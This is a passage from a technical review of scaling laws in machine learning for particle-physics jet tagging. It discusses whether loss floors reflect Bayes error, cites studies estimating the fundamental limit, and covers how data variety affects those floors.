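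Vigl and colleagues found that training for several passes over the same jets lowered B and left β about the same, but took roughly ten times the computation. Based on their fitted constants, repetition had the same effect as using about 2.7 times as many jets. They fixed E at the same value in both fits, so the comparison does not test whether repetition moves the floor.

E fell from 0.74 to 0.33 when the network was given more information about each jet. All of the original 0.74 may have been Bayes error for a network given only momentum and direction, so the fall does not show that any of it was avoidable with the original inputs.

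*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling experiments in high-energy physics (HEP), orders the limits as

Bayes error from the raw detector data ≤ Bayes error from the chosen inputs ≤ E

An experiment in the guide shows the first gap. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 5 million jets without labels, which is a form of self-supervised pretraining. It learned to compress each jet into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the particles from that list. They then froze the autoencoder and trained small classifiers on the compressed jets. The classifiers reached a lower loss with lists of 128 numbers than with lists of 8. As with other frozen features, a classifier cannot recover what the autoencoder discarded. The resulting error is Bayes error on the compressed task, but it is avoidable for someone who still has the original jets.

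### How close jet classifiers are to the Bayes error

Physicists have also tried to calculate the best possible performance directly. In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) trained generative models on simulated jets and used the jets they generated as a new data set. These models give the probability of every jet they produce, so the best possible classifier is known. It compares a jet's probability under the model of top-quark jets with its probability under the model of ordinary jets. Existing classifiers fell well short of this optimum.

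Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025) dispute that gap in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*. With an improved version of the same kind of model, they found an even larger gap. When both kept the same fraction of top-quark jets, the theoretical optimum let through less than a tenth as many ordinary jets as the best classifier. But with a second kind of generative model, which does not sort the particles' properties into bins, the difference was less than a factor of two.

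To find out which model was misleading, Pang and colleagues trained the first on jets from the second, for which they could calculate the true optimum. The first model's probabilities implied a far better separation than was possible. They conclude that current classifiers may already be close to the limit for these inputs, which were the momentum and direction of up to 40 particles. However, a classifier could partly tell the second model's jets from the originals, so that model may have blurred some real differences between the two classes.

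The size of the gap also depends on the type of jet. *The fundamental limit of jet tagging* (Koller and Reyes-González, 2026) extended the original method to jets from W, Z and Higgs bosons and found much smaller gaps than for top quarks.

This work makes it plausible that much of the 0.74 floor for momentum and direction is Bayes error, but does not establish it, because the calculations compare two classes at a time and the floor comes from a ten-class task.

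### Whether saturation is a feature of small data sets

Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, found no clear floor when they trained transformers on a larger collection of about a billion jets from seven sources, with 210 classes. This was supervised pretraining for other jet tasks, so its own learning curve shows how loss changes with the number of labelled jets. They fitted small training runs with a law that has separate terms for model size and amount of data. They then used it to predict, to within 1%, the losses of five larger models that took up to 113 times as much computation.

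The fit gave β = 0.059 but could not determine the floor, E, which might be anything from 0 to about 0.2. The accurate forecasts do not determine E either. A curve with no floor and β = 0.059 has the same height and slope at 60 million jets as one with a floor of 0.2 and β = 0.075. At 3 billion jets, the number that the five large models processed, the two curves differ by 0.006, close to the largest error in the forecasts.

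A curve with such a small exponent can also look flat without being near a floor. If E is zero, training on ten times as many jets reduces the part of the loss that depends on data by only 13%.

Earlier jet studies, including one by Vigl and colleagues, reported that performance saturates. Uslu, Nachman and Ré suggest this was mainly because those studies used about a tenth as many jets. They hypothesize that each particle carries little information, so small models soon learn what they can from a small dataset, while a larger one leaves more to learn.

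The explanation works for a plateau in model size or computation, but not for one in the number of jets. With a fixed set of jets, larger models and more passes over the data eventually stop helping, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and new jets would lower the plateau. Vigl and colleagues, however, estimated their floors by increasing the number of jets. For the same task and inputs, more jets bring the curve closer to its floor, so saturation should be more visible in a larger collection. The results more likely differ because of the tasks, which had ten classes in one study and 210 in the other.

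*How to scale your HEP ML models* supports this reading with an even larger collection, about 11 billion simulated jets from ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. With the full inputs, the loss followed a power law in computation with no visible bend. But a model given only the particles' energy and momentum was already close to its floor. The jets were the same, so in this comparison the inputs determined whether the curve saturated.

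A learning curve can also have a floor that the available data don't reveal. The guide includes an artificial problem with a known floor of 0.0100. A fit to the part of the curve closest to the floor gave 0.0101, but the middle of the power-law stretch gave no indication of the error at which the curve would level off.

This limits what comparisons of training methods and architectures can show. In the ATLAS experiments, training the network on four extra tasks, such as identifying where each particle's track began, lowered the main classification loss at every computing budget tested. Since the curves had not begun to level off, the extra tasks could have lowered E, or only B. Uslu, Nachman and Ré compared their largest general-purpose transformer with OmniLearned, a network with built-in knowledge of physics that was pretrained on the same jets. The two networks identified top-quark jets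 with 94.3% and 94.4% accuracy. But Uslu, Nachman and Ré fitted a scaling law only to their own architecture, so the two networks' floors can't be compared.

### New sources of data

A new source of data can lower E if the old one lacked cases that occur in the test set. Suppose one test image in ten shows a kind of scene that never appears in the training data, and the model gets half of these images wrong. These mistakes add 5 percentage points to the test error, and adding more images from the old source will never remove them. Adding training images of those scenes could remove them without changing the inputs or the Bayes error.

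More varied pretraining data can also help without more examples. Uslu and colleagues added decays of hypothetical heavy particles to their supervised pretraining data while keeping the number of jets the same, and the loss after fine-tuning fell at every model size. Their estimates of E were not reliable enough to show whether the floor moved.

In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) built training sets of 5,000 to a million satellite scenes. They balanced each set across sensors, landscapes, population densities and other conditions so that larger sets would add variety, not just more of the same kinds of scene. The pretraining loss kept falling as a power law up to a million scenes, but increasing the model from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters made almost no difference. The plateau in model size was therefore probably due to limited data.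 However, they did not train on equally large sets of similar scenes, so their results do not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

It is harder to tell whether a better simulator lowers the plateau. Vigl and colleagues note that their classifiers, trained on a fast simulation, levelled off sooner than those in another study, trained on ATLAS's detailed simulation, and suggest that the quality of the simulation may limit performance. But the two studies also involved different kinds of jets. And when the simulator produces both the training and the test jets, replacing it changes the Bayes error as well as E. To find out, physicists would need to train one classifier on each simulation and test both on the same jets.
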